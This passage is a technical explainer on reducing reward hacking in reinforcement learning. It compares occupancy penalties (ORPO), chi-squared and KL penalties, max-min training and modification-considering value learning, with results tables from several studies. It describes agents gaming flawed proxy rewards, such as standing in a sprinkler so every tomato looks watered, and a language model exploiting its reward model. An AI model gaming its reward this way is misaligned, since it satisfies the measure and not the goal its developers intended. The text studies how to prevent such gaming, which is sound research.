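5. Update the policy with PPO, using the adjusted rewards.

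To penalise the occupancy KL instead, step 4 subtracts λd̂.

In the running example, the new policy has 0.66 times as many "on task, stays" visits as the reference and 1.34 times as many of the other two kinds. With λ = 0.1, ORPO adds 0.10 to the reward for staying and subtracts 0.10 for leaving and for each step off task. An action-KL penalty in the reward with the same coefficient would subtract 0.069 for leaving and nothing for steps off task.

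### Where the estimate can fail

The classifier may not train for long enough. Liu and colleagues found that its loss in the original traffic experiment stayed near 1.4, the value a classifier gets by always rating the two policies equally likely. With more updates per round, the loss fell below 0.2, and the share of ORPO's visits that fell outside the reference's data roughly halved, from 0.038% to 0.018%. But in the glucose test, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the original classifier's output with the exact log ratio and found that the two matched well.

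Even a longer-trained classifier can miss rare behaviour. In the pandemic test, the proxy reward leaves out a political cost. Liu and colleagues' reference policy scores −12.01 under both the proxy and the true reward, so it apparently never incurs that cost. Their ORPO policy scores −10.61 on the proxy and −12.84 on the true reward, so it incurs the cost and must reach situations the reference policy avoids. Yet the classifier flagged none of them.

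The algorithm also magnifies small errors by exponentiating the classifier's output, so an error of 1 in d̂ changes the estimated ratio by a factor of 2.7. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the size of the penalty on any one step, and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Without the limit, training crashed with numerical errors. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect.

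Dropping the top 1% of samples can remove the visits that account for most of the divergence. If an exploit makes up 1% of visits and is 10,000 times as common as under the reference policy, it contributes nearly all of a chi-squared divergence of 100. Without those samples, the estimate is close to zero. Because √χ² is in the denominator, the low estimate increases the penalty on the exploit, but the per-step limit then caps that penalty.

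Huang and Jiang, in *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient*, study a related problem with fixed datasets. They show that clipping large visit ratios is enough to estimate an occupancy measure but not its gradient, so they use a smoother form of clipping. Their method estimates the gradient by regression, working forward one time step at a time. This method could replace the adjusted reward in ORPO, but a chi-squared penalty would still need an estimate of the visits.

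### Five tests of reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings where optimising the proxy alone leads to reward hacking:

| Test | Task | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Drive some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Set the level of lockdown | Leaves out political cost | Imitates real and hand-written government strategies |
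| Glucose | Give insulin to a simulated diabetes patient | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | Imitates a tuned insulin controller |
| Gridworld | Water tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered | Trained on the true reward, then given 10% random actions |
| Language model | Respond to prompts | Uses a reward model with 70 million parameters | A 1.4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations |

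For the language model, the "true" reward is the score from a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters. This score only approximates quality, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

They trained each combination of penalty and coefficient with five random seeds. These are the median true rewards at the best coefficient, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

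| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
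| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The difference is clearest in glucose control, where the state-action chi-squared penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, while neither action penalty improved on the reference. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, which an occupancy penalty penalises directly.

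In traffic, the advantage was small, and penalising state visits with chi-squared did much worse than either action penalty. Liu and colleagues describe both traffic rewards as depending partly on acceleration, which the agent chooses directly. That may explain the poor result, since the guarantee for state visits covers only rewards that don't depend on the action. In the pandemic test, the best occupancy penalty closed only 21% of the gap.

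A chi-squared penalty on state-action visits worked better than a KL penalty in all four control tests. But ORPO takes the square root of the chi-squared divergence and not of the KL divergence, so the square root may explain some or all of the difference.

The comparison between action and visitation penalties may also depend on where training applies each one. Laidlaw and colleagues describe action penalties as terms added to the loss, while ORPO changes the reward. If the control experiments used a loss term, some of ORPO's advantage could come from accounting for how each action affects later divergences, and an action KL penalty in the reward might have done better than one in the loss.

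### Choosing a coefficient without the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficient for each penalty by its true reward, which a developer normally can't observe. Their full results show how much this choice matters. For chi-squared, they tried the same seven coefficients with each kind of penalty. This table counts how many gave a median true reward above the reference policy's:

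| Chi-squared penalty on | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| States | 1 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| State-action pairs | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The penalty on state-action visits was therefore the least sensitive to its coefficient, although some seeds can fail even when the median is good. In the traffic environment, halving the best coefficient lowered the median only from −1.15 to −1.35, but it raised the standard deviation across seeds from 0.06 to 30.

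The theory's recommended penalty coefficient is λ = σ̃√(1 − r²), where σ̃ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. When the penalty was on state-action visits, the best coefficient was 0.2σ̃ in three tests and 0.02σ̃ in the pandemic test. The formula gives 0.2σ̃ when r = 0.98, so a developer who assumed a modest correlation would have chosen a much stronger penalty than the one that worked best.

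The largest coefficient they tested was σ̃. At that strength, the finite-variance bound implies that no policy's proxy gain can exceed its penalty, so the reference policy maximises the exact objective. Training still moved the policies away from the reference, and the true reward rose from 5.86 to 7.99 in the gridworld and fell from −72.6 to −113.3 in glucose control. Unless the reported σ̃ is much too low, these policies weren't maximising the exact objective, and the theorem doesn't explain the gridworld gain or rule out the glucose-control loss.

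Liu and colleagues suggest that developers who estimate r from a scored sample use the lower end of a confidence interval. With 200 independent samples and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.60. Consecutive steps of one trajectory are not independent, so in practice the interval would be wider. A better estimate of r wouldn't correct errors in the classifier.

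### The language-model test

For single responses, action and occupancy penalties are the same, so the language-model test compares only chi-squared with KL. Chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, from a reference score of 16.37. Chi-squared was also less sensitive to the coefficient. It beat the reference at five of the nine values tested, spanning a factor of 100, and KL at only two.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare the trained models' responses with the reference model's. At the best coefficients, the median win rate was 52.8% with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with the KL penalty. The five chi-squared runs all had win rates between 52.0% and 54.0%, but one KL run resulted in reward hacking and had a win rate of only 11.9%.

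The gradients complicate this result. Writing z for π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the two penalties add these terms to the loss for each sampled response:

KL: λ(log z + 1/z − 1)

Chi-squared: λ(z + 1/z − 2)

Their averages equal the KL and chi-squared divergences, but their gradients in on-policy training do not match. The KL term is the k3 estimator, which in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Differentiating the chi-squared term in the same way gives

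E_π[(z − 1/z) ∇log π] = ½∇χ²(π ‖ π_ref) + ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The test therefore compared a forward-KL penalty with the same penalty plus half the chi-squared divergence. Since forward KL hardly penalises rare exploits, it makes sense that adding chi-squared helped. But the test doesn't show how chi-squared compares with the reverse KL in the usual RLHF objective.

### Max-min training against ORPO

Liu and colleagues compared ORPO with max-min training, which optimises for the worst correlated reward, in the same five settings. They also tested ORPO with longer classifier training, and the linear version of max-min training, which relies on known features. These are the worst-case results, in standard deviations of the reward under the reference:

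| | ORPO | ORPO, longer classifier training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Gridworld | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 | – |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-min training greatly improved the worst case in most settings. However, the reference policy scores 0 on this measure, because every reward in the set has the same average under that policy, so an exact max-min optimum could never be negative. These policies fall short of that optimum, and none of these worst-case scores guarantees an improvement over the reference. The scores also exclude visits outside the reference's data, where the reward could be arbitrarily low.

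If the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features, the linear method's worst-case score is 0.20 in the traffic test and 0.65 in the pandemic test. These scores fall to −0.12 and −0.17 with the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacks.

On the actual true reward, the results are more mixed (traffic is not in thousands here):

| | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, longer classifier training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
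|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

ORPO beat max-min in the traffic, gridworld and language-model tests, and lost in the pandemic and glucose tests. Training the classifier for longer helped in the pandemic and glucose tests but reduced the true reward in traffic and the gridworld.

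Liu and colleagues measured average performance in the traffic and pandemic tests by sampling 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations. In their plots, max-min had the highest average and lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, though the linear version was ahead at some correlations. In the gridworld, where they sampled only 20 rewards, max-min had the highest average throughout.

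Liu and colleagues tried several assumed correlations for max-min training and chose among them mainly by worst-case performance, which doesn't require the true reward. The choice still matters a great deal. Across nine correlations in each of the four control tests, max-min training achieved a higher true reward than the reference policy in 13 of 36 cases, and ORPO in 15. At r = 0.1, max-min training's true reward was well below the reference policy's in all four tests, even though assuming a low correlation should make the training cautious.

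ORPO's gridworld scores in this sweep were all below 1, with coefficients from 0.021 to 0.05. Laidlaw and colleagues reported 8.61 at 0.025 and 7.99 at 0.05. A gap this large suggests that the two setups differed in some important way.

### When no coefficient gives the right ranking

A penalty might fail even with perfect estimates if the hack yields too much reward or the intended behaviour is too far from the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this possibility in four gridworlds. For each of ten seeds, they compared three policies. The frozen policy trained in a version of the environment without the hack and then stopped learning. The hacking policy trained on the flawed reward, and the intended policy trained on the true reward.

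They scored each policy by its observed return J minus λ times its occupancy divergence D from the frozen policy. The intended policy outscores the frozen one only if λ is below (J_intended − J_frozen)/D_intended. If the hack diverges more from the frozen policy than the intended policy does, the intended policy outscores the hack only if λ is above (J_hack − J_intended)/(D_hack − D_intended).

Suppose the observed returns are 10 for the frozen policy, 12 for the intended one and 20 for the hack. If the intended policy's divergence is 2 and the hack's is 3, λ must be below 1 for the intended policy to score higher than the frozen one and above 8 for it to score higher than the hack, so no coefficient works. If the intended policy's divergence is only 0.2, any λ between about 2.9 and 10 works.

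This table shows the share of seeds for which at least one coefficient ranked the intended policy first. The random policies choose better actions more often, and the nearly greedy policies take the best action except when they explore at random, 5% of the time.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
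| Random, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Nearly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable coefficient existed in only 42 of the 160 cases. None existed in Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10 while a diamond is worth 1.

The test doesn't train any policy with ORPO. The policy that maximises the penalised reward could be a fourth one that improves on the frozen policy without matching the intended one. Even with a coefficient that ranks these three policies correctly, some other hack could still score highest.

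Opryshko and colleagues instead predict how learning from each new experience would change the policy. The agent discards the experience if its current estimate of future reward is higher for the policy trained without that experience. This performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. The method needs initial data without hacking and an initial reward estimate that isn't already higher for the hack.

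### Why the results differ

ORPO worked in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato gridworld, but a suitable coefficient was rare in Opryshko and colleagues' version. The distance between the reference policy and the intended behaviour helps explain the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues' reference was a policy trained on the true reward, with random actions added, so it was already close to good behaviour. The sprinkler was also at the end of a narrow corridor, where the reference would seldom go. Opryshko and colleagues' reference was a frozen policy trained in a different version of the environment, and it could be much further from the intended policy.

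ORPO can also score well on the true reward but very badly in the worst case. The true reward is only one of many reward functions that correlate with the proxy, and the worst of these may penalise harmless changes in behaviour. Max-min training gives up some reward in the likely cases to protect against unlikely ones, which is worthwhile only if the designers consider those unlikely reward functions plausible.

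None of these three studies tests an occupancy penalty on language-model agents that use tools or work over several turns. If the state is the full transcript, such a test might not need a classifier, because the agent's token probabilities already give the visit ratio. A penalty on changes to files or other external states would still need an estimate of that ratio.
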